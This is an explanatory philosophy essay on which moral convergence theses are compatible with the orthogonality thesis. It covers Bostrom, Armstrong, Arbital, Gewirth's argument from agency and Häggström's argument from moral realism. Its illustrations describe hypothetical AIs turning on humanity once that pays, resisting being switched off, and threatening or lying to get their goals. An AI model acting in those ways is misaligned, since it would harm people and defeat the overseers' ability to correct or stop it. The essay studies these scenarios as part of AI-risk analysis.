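# Which moral convergence theses are compatible with the orthogonality thesis

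## What the orthogonality thesis and moral convergence theses say

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence does not settle what it ultimately wants, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including a trivial or terrible one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, and people who argue that advanced AI is dangerous often start from it. Moral convergence theses, which belong to an older line of thought in ethics, are claims that agents of some kind would come to share a morality if they had enough knowledge or reflected enough. Whether these theses conflict with orthogonality, as they appear to, depends on which convergence thesis one has in mind and which of several claims one means by "orthogonality".

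### Bostrom's thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal (Bostrom, 2012). In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom pictures intelligence and motivation as perpendicular (orthogonal) axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible agent.

In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". It does not include wisdom or good judgement about what is worth doing. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the longest early defence of the thesis, *General Purpose Intelligence* (Armstrong 2013). He thinks "efficiency" would be a better word, because all that matters is whether the agent achieves its goals across varied situations. Some philosophers use "rationality" in a richer sense,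 which may require an agent to respond to reasons for or against the ends themselves. Bostrom words his thesis to exclude that standard. A superintelligence is therefore an agent far more capable than the best humans in almost every domain, whether or not it is good.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. For a man who takes a second job to pay for his daughter's schooling, the job is an instrumental goal, and he will drop it if the school waives the fees.

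The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible everywhere its influence can ever reach. The example is older than the thesis; Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits it to a 2003 work by Bostrom. Such a machine would want steel, electricity and its own survival only for the sake of paperclips. It might also do science, or be pleasant to people, for as long as that helped. Bostrom makes the point with a machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi. It may cooperate with us for years, but once it expects more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

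Bostrom also proposes the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. Despite its name, this is not a moral convergence thesis. A paperclip maximizer and a digit calculator that both hoard energy have no morality in common, and each would take the other's energy if it could.

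Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a website of explanations about AI and mathematics, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that at least one possible design for an intelligent mind pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that such a mind need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything in order to keep wanting them. Arbital offers a thought experiment for people who doubt that something so clever could care about something so stupid. If rich aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty, and we would not forget to eat while doing it. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning without being paid, which supports the weak form. The example gives less support to the strong form, because the humans in it have an ordinary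 human reason to make paperclips. Someone could accept that the planning is possible and still suspect that a mind without such a reason would have to avoid thinking about how pointless its goal was, and would be less intelligent as a result. Arbital accepts that the strong form would be false if this were so.

### The exceptions

Bostrom qualifies his thesis. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these require memory. To have a goal, an agent may need to connect it to its decision processes, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. And a mind that can rewrite itself and has "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for long.

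Armstrong writes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient, and it is hard to see how an agent with that wish could have become intelligent. Others are too complex for an agent to function with, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time. Armstrong excludes both kinds. He also considers only highly intelligent agents, since it is always possible to make an agent less intelligent. His restricted thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence.

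The 2014 blog post *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* argues that these exceptions, strictly speaking, defeat the thesis's basic point, because enormous regions of possible goals cannot be combined with enormous regions of possible intelligence. It compares Bostrom's 2012 text, which describes "weak constraints" on the possible pairings, with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which drops the word "weak" and refers to qualifications instead. The objection is fair against a thesis with no exceptions, but it matters much less for how people use the thesis. Maximizing paperclips is a simple goal unrelated to the maximizer's own intelligence, so none of the exceptions applies to it. The same is true of wanting to rule the world or to see other people suffer.

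Bostrom adds another limit in a footnote. The thesis implies that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but not that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal", even for engineers who already knew how to build one.

### Three readings

That footnote is easy to miss, and people use the phrase "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims of different strength:

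- Possibility: a highly intelligent agent with nearly any final goal could exist, whether or not anyone could make it.
- Buildability: people could make such an agent, supposing that they can make highly intelligent machines at all.
- Independence: an agent's intelligence tells us nothing about its goals.

Independence can fail even when possibility and buildability hold. Let *i* be a level of intelligence and *g* a final goal. On the possibility reading, for almost every pair (*i*, *g*), some possible agent has both. On the independence reading, P(*g* | *i*) = P(*g*), so learning how intelligent an agent is does not change the probability that it has goal *g*. Suppose people build many machines, and 99% of the superintelligent ones turn out kind but only half of the less intelligent ones do. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible in that world and may well be among the remaining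 1%, but independence fails because high intelligence is strong evidence of kindness.

The independence reading also needs a population over which to define its probabilities. The population could be every logically possible mind, but there is no agreed way to count those. If it is the AI systems that companies build, the question is empirical and depends on how they are built.

Bostrom and Armstrong mostly argue about which agents are possible and which we could build. Armstrong explicitly leaves aside whether an agent's goals and intelligence could each change freely over time. For agents that can exist in theory, he uses AIXI, a mathematical specification of an ideal agent that pursues any reward signal it is given. AIXI cannot be computed, but we can imagine a similar super-agent whose task is to design a machine that could run in our universe and serve the same goal. If the super-agent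 would succeed, such a machine can exist. For agents we could build, he starts from human beings, whose motives range from those of saints to those of serial killers. If a human has ever had a goal, and we can program human-level AIs, then presumably we can program one with that goal. He also lists several ways to extend the range further. He claims only that this makes the thesis more likely to hold for agents we could build, and for them he defends a weaker claim, that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on the final goals an agent could have.

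Bostrom likewise describes the points on his graph as logically possible agents. He also concludes that building a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi would be no less possible, and "probably technically easier", than building one that values human welfare. This is a guess about which goals are easier to install, and it has no bearing on whether more intelligent machines are more likely to have one goal than another.

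Bostrom's and Armstrong's wording nonetheless invites the independence reading. Bostrom writes of "the independence of intelligence and final goals", and Armstrong's abstract describes the two as "independent of each other". The *Orthogonality Thesis* page on LessWrong, a forum and wiki, states that an agent can have any combination of intelligence and final goal, "that is", the two can vary independently, as if these were the same claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* goes in a single sentence from "no intrinsic relationship" to the much weaker claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes only a claim about possibility: "In principle, intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal".

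Critics also read the thesis in the strong way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes it as assuming an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and objects that this is biologically and psychologically unrealistic because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If that is right, it is a good reason to doubt that intelligence and values are independent in animals, but it gives little reason to doubt Bostrom's claim that a mind with a different origin could combine great skill with an odd goal.

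Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good it can and worries a lot about AI. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Sasha Cooper (2022) argues that many effective altruists defend the easy claim that unfriendly AI is theoretically possible, then rely on the harder claim that intelligence and motivation have almost no relation and AI is therefore very unlikely to share human aims. In one of Cooper's polls, 14 of 16 people said there is no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In another poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Cooper estimates that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis take it to be about independence, a wide range that reflects how little such small polls can settle.

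Cooper is right that a bare possibility tells us almost nothing about how likely a bad outcome is. Independence between intelligence and goals would not tell us much either, because kindness could be common at every level of intelligence if designers aimed at kind machines and usually succeeded. But the modest readings are still of some use. Arbital presents the thesis as a premise for concluding that a nice AI is possible and that, if we botch the attempt to make one, the AI will not fix our mistake by deciding to be nice. Armstrong says that for AI designers the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals. A believer in moral convergence may want to dispute that warning.

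### What a moral convergence thesis claims

A moral convergence thesis is a claim that the agents in some domain, under some conditions, would come to share moral beliefs, motives or conduct. Such a claim is hard to assess without knowing the domain, the conditions and what the agents would share. For example, "everyone would agree in the end" could be about living humans after a long debate or about every mind in the universe.

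*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". This is the thesis that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. The essay argues that this is unlikely. Armstrong argues against a different claim, that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of goals humans now have. A person could accept either claim and reject the other. Forethought also distinguishes the view that humans, aliens and AIs would all converge from the view that only beings with similar starting points would, in which case humans might agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs.

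The conditions usually involve some idealization. Idealized humans are humans as they would be with full information, no errors of reasoning and a long time to reflect. If two people disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society, they would agree if both knew the consequences. If one of them instead thinks ending a life is wrong whatever the consequences, they may still disagree after learning them.

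A moral convergence thesis may claim that agents would come to hold the same moral beliefs (belief convergence) or that they would come to be moved by the same moral ends (motivational convergence). The difference matters because two people may both believe that stealing is wrong while only one of them is any less inclined to steal. Philosophers disagree about how closely moral belief and motivation are connected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), motivational internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely make a moral judgement without being motivated, at least to some degree, to abide by it. That motivation may still be weak, and a stronger desire, depression or weakness of will can defeat it. If a thief calls stealing wrong but feels no reluctance to steal, an internalist will say that he is insincere or doesn't understand the word. Motivational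 externalism is the view that the link between moral judgement and motivation is contingent, so the thief may mean what he says and not care. The literature calls such a person an amoralist, and much of the dispute is about whether one could exist.

Behind this lies the question of whether there is anything for agents to converge on. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants. If realism is true, slavery was wrong even in societies where nearly everyone, perhaps including some of the slaves, accepted it. Moral anti-realism is the view that there are no such truths. One anti-realist, the philosopher J. L. Mackie, held that moral talk is about properties that nothing has, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it on his account to talk about unicorns. Another kind of anti-realist is the subjectivist, for whom calling an outcome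 better comes down, in the simplest version, to preferring it. (Academic philosophers often class subjectivism as a mild sort of realism, as Forethought notes, but it has no truths that are independent of what people want.)

Moral realism gives us more reason to expect agreement, since careful inquirers into the same truths might reach the same answers, as they do in arithmetic. It does not guarantee agreement, because some agents might never find the truths, or might find them and not care. An anti-realist can also expect agreement, for example among creatures that start with similar desires. So knowing whether moral truths exist is not enough to predict which agents would come to share a morality.

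A paperclip maximizer is dangerous because its intelligence serves its goal without changing it. Some convergence theses imply that the goal would eventually change, because a machine able to out-think every human philosopher would also come to see what is right and act on it. If those theses are true, there seems to be less reason to fear a superintelligence.

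## Which convergence claims contradict the orthogonality thesis

A convergence thesis contradicts the possibility reading of orthogonality only if it implies that high intelligence alone necessarily rules out a broad class of final goals. The claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral implies this, but many other convergence theses don't. For example, someone who thinks all humans would agree about ethics after enough reflection can still accept everything Bostrom claims about possible minds.

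### The five parts of a convergence thesis

It is easier to compare convergence theses after splitting each one into five parts:

- Agents: who would converge, for example living humans, all superintelligences, or the AIs that companies build.
- Conditions: what has to be true of those agents or their situation, such as full information or a long time to reflect.
- What they share: moral beliefs, moral motives, or only conduct.
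- Content: how much they agree about, from a single point (suffering is bad) up to a complete morality.
- Force: whether they would converge necessarily, probably or only sometimes.

The thesis of widespread, accurate and motivational convergence concerns how likely most people with power are to converge on a belief and a motive under "reasonably good" conditions. By this, Forethought means that there are no major blockers, such as an early event that makes a very good future impossible for all later generations. These people must share a broad understanding of what makes the future good. They must also share the demanding motive of wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. A woman who fights racism, but would carry on exactly as before if she learned that something else did more good, does not have this motive.

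People often leave one or more of these parts unstated, and the force is especially easy to miss. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists as one possibility that most intelligent beings in the multiverse share similar preferences. On this view, there are facts about what one should prefer, and species that manage to build intergalactic civilizations tend to discover them. "Most" and "tend to" make this a claim about what usually happens, though it could be mistaken for the claim that intelligence always leads to morality. Dai allows for occasional paperclip maximizers, which would be a minor presence or would lose out to more sophisticated minds, so the view does not contradict their possibility.

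### When a convergence thesis and orthogonality clash

We can derive a contradiction only if "final goal" means everything an agent wants for its own sake, together with how much it wants each thing. If a final goal could be one want among several, a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and also loved human beings would count as having the goal of making paperclips, and even a proof that every superintelligence is kind would be compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's examples fit the first meaning. He imagines an AI whose "sole fundamental goal" is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

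With that settled, we can put the two claims side by side:

1. Possibility: for almost every final goal *g*, there could be a superintelligence whose final goal is *g*.
2. Universal convergence: there could not be a superintelligence that lacks the moral motive *m*.

Let S(*x*) mean that *x* is superintelligent, F(*x*, *g*) that *x* has final goal *g*, and M(*x*) that *x* has the motive *m*. Let ◇ mean "possibly" and □ mean "necessarily". Claim 1 is that ◇∃*x*(S(*x*) ∧ F(*x*, *g*)) for almost every *g*, and claim 2 is that □∀*x*(S(*x*) → M(*x*)).

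Let *E* be the set of final goals that leave out *m*. If *m* is concern for human welfare, *E* contains maximizing paperclips, calculating pi and counting sand. Claim 2 implies that no superintelligence could have any goal in *E*. Claim 1 implies that the goals no superintelligence could have are few or peculiar. Both claims can be true if the goals in *E* are few or peculiar, but they contradict each other if *E* is broad. "Broad" is vague, and there is no agreed way to count goals, but *E* is broad by any reasonable standard if it contains nearly every simple goal unrelated to morality.

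A convergence claim can contradict the orthogonality thesis even if it has little moral content. One example is the claim that every superintelligence necessarily cares somewhat about suffering. An agent could satisfy it while being unjust, dishonest and indifferent to freedom. But it excludes every final goal that gives suffering no weight, including the pure paperclip maximizer's, so it contradicts the possibility reading even if the required weight is only one part in a trillion. The contradiction remains even though the claim hardly constrains behaviour, since for each goal it excludes, it permits a nearly identical one, such as paperclips plus a trace of concern for suffering. That is a good reason not to take much comfort from the claim.

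Whether a convergence thesis contradicts orthogonality also depends on the kind of necessity it involves. Bostrom claims that agents with almost any goal are logically possible, while Armstrong claims that they could exist in our universe. If the laws of physics or the limits of real computers prevent an immoral mind from becoming very intelligent, Armstrong's claim is false, but Bostrom's can still be true. The view that immoral superintelligences could exist but would always think less efficiently than moral ones contradicts only the strong form of orthogonality, which says that a paperclip maximizer needs no special defects.

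### What it takes to contradict the possibility reading

Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* argues that critics of orthogonality similarly need to show that an agent could not have or learn some problem-solving abilities unless it wanted particular things. Showing that a superintelligence would be good at moral reasoning isn't enough, because an agent can answer moral questions well without wanting to act on the answers.

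Armstrong lists what anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must accept. There must be some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. A designer with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail to make an algorithm with that goal, a human society would fail after a million years of work, and no training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, but he notes that the later ones follow from the first, so they illustrate how strong it is without adding independent reasons to reject it. Someone with a good argument that intelligence requires morality should accept the whole list, just as someone who has seen the proof that there is no largest prime accepts that nobody will find one in a million years.

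One item on Armstrong's list, that a rich human society highly motivated to achieve G would be unable to do so, does not seem to follow. He thinks such a failure would run counter to everything we know about human nature. But a society that makes paperclips because some powerful being will otherwise destroy it has paperclips only as an instrumental goal. A believer in universal convergence can admit that this society would succeed, and deny only that a highly intelligent agent could want paperclips for their own sake.

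Universal claims are also vulnerable because a single counterexample refutes them. Arbital considers all the minds that a million bits could specify. A claim that some mind has a certain property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true, and a claim that no mind has it has as many chances to be false. This is a reason to be suspicious of sentences that begin "any intelligent being would", but it doesn't refute them. If intelligence excludes some goal, none of the minds will be an exception, however many there are. Arbital concedes that a sceptic could compare a mind that wants paperclips to a mind that thinks 2 + 2 = 5, which might exist somewhere in the space yet be weak or defective. The count therefore supports only a very weak form of orthogonality. Stronger forms depend on Arbital's other arguments, such as the one that scientific research is just as useful for making paperclips as for helping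 people.

### Incompleteness and Convergence

The possibility reading is not the only one that a convergence thesis can contradict. Armstrong describes two counter-theses, and both concern the superintelligences that humans could design, so they bear on buildability:

- Incompleteness: there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by us could have.
- Convergence: every superintelligence designed by us would have one of a small set of goals.

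Convergence implies Incompleteness, because if all our superintelligences had one of a few goals, every other goal would be out of reach. Incompleteness does not imply Convergence. If we could never build a superintelligence that enjoyed cruelty, but could build one to maximize paperclips, compose symphonies, count sand or do any of a million other harmless or careless things, large categories of goals would be out of reach, but the remaining goals would not form a small set. Since buildability covers nearly every final goal, Incompleteness is enough to contradict it, and a critic does not need to prove Convergence.

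An argument against Convergence may therefore not establish buildability. Armstrong's main argument against Convergence is that people or machines with some goal G would want their superintelligence to share it. If they suspected that its goals would drift, they would try everything they could to stop this. Convergence requires that they fail for the vast majority of goals, even when warned in advance, which Armstrong reasonably thinks is very unlikely. But he grants that the argument has less force against Incompleteness, the easiest counter-thesis to defend, since it is more plausible that a few types of goal would be unreachable despite being possible in theory.

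He also asks why a failure to install the goals we want should lead to a narrow set of goals. Accidents and faulty engineering could just as easily produce a wider range. The fact that AI developers often fail to get the goals they aimed for is therefore not evidence for Convergence, let alone for convergence on morality.

Someone could reject the orthogonality thesis and be more worried about AI as a result. Arbital reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives significant probability to the hypothesis that powerful AI systems could keep only some kinds of goal stable, perhaps because we can adequately supervise only goals about the system's own sensory data. Goals friendly to humans might then be among those the systems couldn't keep stable. In the comments on Arbital's entry, Christiano writes that if orthogonality fails, human values seem much more likely than paperclip-making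 to be ruled out as goals.

### Weakening one part at a time

The strongest convergence thesis is that every superintelligence would necessarily have fully moral motives. We can change one of its five parts at a time and check whether the result still contradicts the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis.

A convergence thesis about humans alone does not contradict the orthogonality thesis. One commenter on *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* proposes that no facts about what to value apply to all possible intelligent beings, but that most humans, once consistent, would share similar preferences. Even if the claim covered necessarily all humans, a machine with a different origin could still want anything. A convergence thesis about the superintelligences that people could build fits the possibility reading, because immoral superintelligences could still exist, but it contradicts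 buildability, because it implies that people could not build one.

Adding a condition can also make a convergence thesis compatible with orthogonality, as long as intelligence does not guarantee that the condition is met. For example, the thesis might be that every fully rational superintelligence would be moral. Bostrom allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. His orthogonality thesis survives if an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack some faculty that this understanding requires. The condition that the agent knows what is morally right is different. Dung discusses an argument from Olle Häggström that combines moral realism with the premises that we can know the moral truths and that moral judgement necessarily motivates. A superintelligence would presumably know whatever can be known about morality, so this condition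 would exclude none of them, and the thesis would again apply to every superintelligence.

The claim that every superintelligence would necessarily hold the correct moral beliefs contradicts the orthogonality thesis only if moral beliefs motivate the agents that hold them, a premise that Häggström's argument supplies. Without that premise, superintelligences could share the correct moral beliefs and still have different final goals. On Dung's account, a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, and might write excellent ethics papers, while caring only about paperclips.

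Agents with different goals can behave alike. A paperclip maximizer and a digit calculator could both keep their promises because each expects to gain by doing so. But the thesis that every superintelligence would keep its promises in all possible circumstances, even when breaking one would produce far more paperclips, rules out a pure paperclip maximizer. An unconditional rule of conduct therefore constrains final goals in much the same way as a shared motive does.

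Reducing the moral content of a convergence claim is much less effective at avoiding the contradiction. Even a single moral point, such as concern for suffering, excludes a broad class of goals. We would have to cut the content until nearly every goal satisfied it, for example to "every superintelligence prefers that its goals succeed". Paperclip maximizers satisfy that claim, and it has no moral content.

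Finally, we can weaken a convergence claim from "necessarily" to "very probably". Dung considers the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral features of the world and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, systems that become superintelligent would by default acquire appropriate moral abilities too. Dung notes that the claim that a superintelligence is very likely to have moral goals is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, though one might say that it conflicts with the spirit of the thesis. If we weaken the claim further to "sometimes", it doesn't conflict with the thesis at all, because nobody doubts that some possible superintelligences are moral.

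### The verdicts compared

If agents with a certain goal are impossible, we cannot build them, so any thesis that contradicts the possibility reading also contradicts the buildability reading. A thesis can, however, contradict buildability without contradicting possibility. The independence reading concerns how often goals and levels of intelligence occur together, so it needs separate treatment. In the table, I assume that some less intelligent agents lack the motives in question, as some humans do. Without that assumption, a world in which every agent was moral would satisfy independence, since we would learn nothing more about an agent's morality from its intelligence.

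| Thesis | Agents; conditions; what they share; content; force | Possibility | Buildability | Independence | What we could infer about a given superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every superintelligence is moral | All superintelligences; none; motive; complete morality; necessarily | Contradicts | Contradicts | Contradicts | It is moral |
| Every superintelligence cares somewhat about suffering | All superintelligences; none; motive; one point; necessarily | Contradicts | Contradicts | Contradicts | It gives suffering some weight, perhaps a negligible one |
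| Every superintelligence knows what is right | All superintelligences; none; belief; complete morality; necessarily | Fits, unless moral belief guarantees motive | Fits, with the same exception | Fits, with the same exception | It can answer moral questions, but may not care about the answers |
| Every fully rational agent is moral | All agents; full rationality; motive; complete morality; necessarily | Fits, unless intelligence guarantees full rationality | Fits, with the same exception | Depends on whether intelligence makes full rationality more likely | Nothing, until we know whether it is fully rational |
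| Every superintelligence we could build has one of a few goals | Superintelligences designed by humans; none; motive; a small set of goals, moral or not; necessarily | Fits | Contradicts | Contradicts, if less intelligent AIs have more varied goals | Its goal is in the set, which may contain nothing good |
| Most advanced species come to share a morality | Species that build intergalactic civilizations; none; motive; most of morality; usually | Fits | Fits | Contradicts, if more intelligent species are likelier to get there | It is probably moral if it arose as those species did |
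| Idealized humans would agree | Humans; full information and long reflection; belief and motive; complete morality; necessarily | Fits | Fits | Fits | Nothing, unless its goals come from idealized humans |
| Superintelligences would cooperate | Superintelligences; each gains from cooperating; conduct; a few rules; usually | Fits | Fits | Fits | It will probably keep the rules while it gains by them |
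| The AIs we build will be moral | AIs that people build; competent and well-meaning designers; motive; most of morality; very probably | Fits | Fits | Depends on why they are moral | It is very probably moral, if such designers built it |

In the last row, whether independence holds depends on why the AIs are moral. If designers succeed equally often at making weak and powerful AIs kind, intelligence is no evidence of kindness and independence can hold. If AIs become kinder because they become more intelligent, as Railton suggests, independence is false. The probability that a given superintelligence is moral could be the same in both cases.

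### Consistency and reassurance

Weakening one part of a moral convergence claim is usually enough to make it compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but most of these changes also remove the reason to feel safe around a superintelligence. If only humans would converge, we can infer nothing about a machine that isn't modelled on humans. If only fully rational agents would converge, we need to know whether the machine is fully rational, and we can't infer that from its skill at planning. If superintelligences would share only moral beliefs, they could know which of their actions were wrong and still do them.

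Changing "necessarily" to "very probably" makes the claim less certain but preserves the prediction that the superintelligence will be moral, which is what people want to know. Bostrom denies that orthogonality makes goals unpredictable. He argues that we can predict a superintelligence's goal if we know what its builders want it to do and they are competent enough to install that goal. A machine copied from a human brain might likewise inherit human motives, though he warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Predictions of this kind are compatible with the possible existence of a paperclip maximizer.

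A high probability that any given superintelligence will be moral is less reassuring if people build many of them and their failures are independent. Suppose each has a 99% chance of being moral. If people build 100 and the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 are moral is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If all 100 are copies of one system, and so all moral or all immoral, the probability is 99%. If superintelligences were necessarily moral, it would be 100% in both cases, which is one reason people find universal convergence attractive.

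A convergence thesis that contradicts orthogonality does not guarantee safety. Dung remarks that orthogonality may be logically stronger than the claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals, and that the weaker claim is the one that matters for the risk. Arbital similarly bases the core of the case for working on AI values on a modest premise, implementation dependence, which holds that the ways humans could build AI are varied enough to produce both AIs that share our values and AIs that do not. If no superintelligence could want to count sand or calculate pi, and the same were true of half of all other goals, orthogonality would be false. But implementation dependence could still be true, and we would still have to be careful about what we built. To remove the danger entirely, a convergence thesis would have to rule out every dangerous goal for the superintelligences we could build.

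## The view that every sufficiently intelligent agent would become moral

A common reaction to the paperclip maximizer is that anything so intelligent would see that it is wrong to kill everyone to make paperclips. Armstrong wrote his defence of the orthogonality thesis partly to make people who react this way argue for their view instead of assuming it. There are two serious arguments for it. The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive the rights of all agents from what any agent must claim for itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes about the risks of AI, formulated an argument from moral realism. If either argument holds for every superintelligence, a pure paperclip maximizer could not be superintelligent, and the possibility reading of orthogonality is false.

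### Gewirth's argument from agency

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth addresses anyone who acts for a purpose, whatever the purpose is, and does not assume that this person cares about being good. András Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, applies the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means machines at least as able as people to reason and to act on purposes. In Kornai's outline, the agent has to accept these steps one after another:

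1. I do something voluntarily, for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, by my own definition of "good".
3. I could not act for any purpose without freedom and well-being.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
5. I have a claim right to my freedom and well-being.
6. Other agents have a claim right to theirs.
7. So every agent has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

A claim right puts a duty on other people. If I have a claim right to my wages, my employer has a duty to pay them. Gewirth's conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, resembles the Golden Rule. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of those they deal with as well as their own. He thinks anyone who denies it contradicts himself.

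A paperclip maximizer can accept the first four steps. It makes paperclips on purpose, it counts them as good in its own sense, and it can't make any if someone switches it off. Kornai points out that freedom and well-being are much like the instrumental goals that Bostrom expects nearly every agent to have. The fifth step introduces a duty. The first four commit the machine only to the claim that it needs certain things, and nothing follows from that about what anyone else ought to do.

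Gewirth answers that an agent who denies having the right must accept that others may take away its freedom and well-being, which contradicts its view that it must have them. But "must" and "may" can be about different things. A chess player must protect her queen if she wants to win, and she also accepts that her opponent may take it. She doesn't contradict herself, because "must" is about what she needs to win and "may" is about what the rules allow. A paperclip maximizer could think of its power supply the same way, and try to stop us from cutting the power without believing that we would wrong it by doing so.

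Someone who accepts the fifth step will find the sixth harder to reject. If I have a right simply because I am an agent, I have no good ground for denying that right to other agents. But if the agent says at the fifth step only that it wants others to leave it alone, all that follows is that other agents want the same, and a paperclip maximizer can know that and still take our factories apart. The fifth step is therefore the best one for a critic to reject. A defender could reply that anyone who lives among other agents has to justify his demands to them, and cannot do so just by listing his needs. That may be true of people, who depend on one another, but a superintelligence could bargain, threaten or lie instead.

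### Whether a proof would bind a machine

Philosophers have disputed Gewirth's argument for decades, so Kornai proposed replacing the dispute with a formal proof that a computer could check. *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) reports that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have since produced one. According to *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), an intelligent agent that understands itself as an agent has to claim freedom and well-being as its rights and grant the same rights to every other agent.

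This is an achievement, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the fifth step. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the premises and definitions that people typed in, but not that a paperclip maximizer has to accept those premises or think in terms of rights at all. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) sets out the modelling decisions behind the formalization, and a critic would now dispute those decisions.

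Kornai hopes that a proof could bind AGIs to ethical principles however powerful they became, just as no AGI can square the circle with ruler and compass. The analogy is flawed because a machine that tries to square the circle will fail whatever it believes, but a machine that tries to kill someone may well succeed. Gewirth's proof would show only that the machine had contradicted itself by killing.

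Kornai acknowledges this difficulty, citing the philosopher Robert Nozick's point that someone who doesn't mind being irrational can keep his beliefs despite any argument. He also admits that people routinely live with contradictions. As an evolutionary remedy, he would like a theorem showing that no system of logic can prove more than its rivals unless it also proves Gewirth's principle. Machines that rejected the principle would then reason less well than those that accepted it, and would tend to lose out to them. Kornai doesn't prove this theorem, and even if he did, it would not rule out a machine that could prove the principle but ignored it.

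Machines that obeyed the principle might also fail to count us as agents. Kornai worries that an AGI could regard us much as we regard termites, which few people have qualms about poisoning. He suggests building AGIs to recognise agents, or proving that any rational agent ought to acquire this ability, which he has not yet done.

The later paper by Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori strengthens the case for tying ethics to reasoning. They argue that if we train an AI to have human values, those values may drift as it develops, but its rationality can only increase, because otherwise more rational machines would outcompete it. A safeguard based on rationality would therefore get stronger as the machine did. But they leave open how reasoning should control a machine's other drives. If an AI combines a theorem prover with a part that tries to maximize some quantity, for example, its builders have to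 decide which part can override the other. They propose testing different designs in a closed environment where the machines can only prove theorems.

If builders can choose which part of a machine controls the other, someone could build one whose reasoning serves its drives, and it could want paperclips. The proposal may be a good way to make moral machines, but it gives no reason to think immoral ones are impossible. Kornai's more recent position has a similar gap. In his April 2025 slides, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, he holds that agents who declare that they can set their own goals thereby submit to Gewirth's principle. But a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips would not need to declare this.

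### The argument from moral truth

Gewirth starts from the agent's own point of view and tries to avoid assuming any values. The other argument assumes that there are moral truths for a superintelligence to discover. Dung reconstructs it from Häggström's work, and with each step written out it goes like this:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. It is possible to know them.
3. A superintelligence would know them, because it is better than any human at finding things out.
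4. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it (strong motivational internalism).
5. So a superintelligence would necessarily have some motivation to do what it ought to do.

Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) examines moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the standard account of what a superintelligence would want. He calls the criticisms "far from conclusive" and takes them as a reason to be less confident in predictions about AI goals, not as a refutation of the orthogonality thesis.

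An exchange about a superintelligence whose only goal is to win at Go shows why the argument needs realism. The philosophers Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent couldn't also realise that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that to this machine "negative utility" means winning fewer games. Killing everyone while winning just as many games would have zero utility, so the machine would reject Müller and Cannon's statement because it is false. More intelligence would make the machine less likely to believe it, as with any other false statement.

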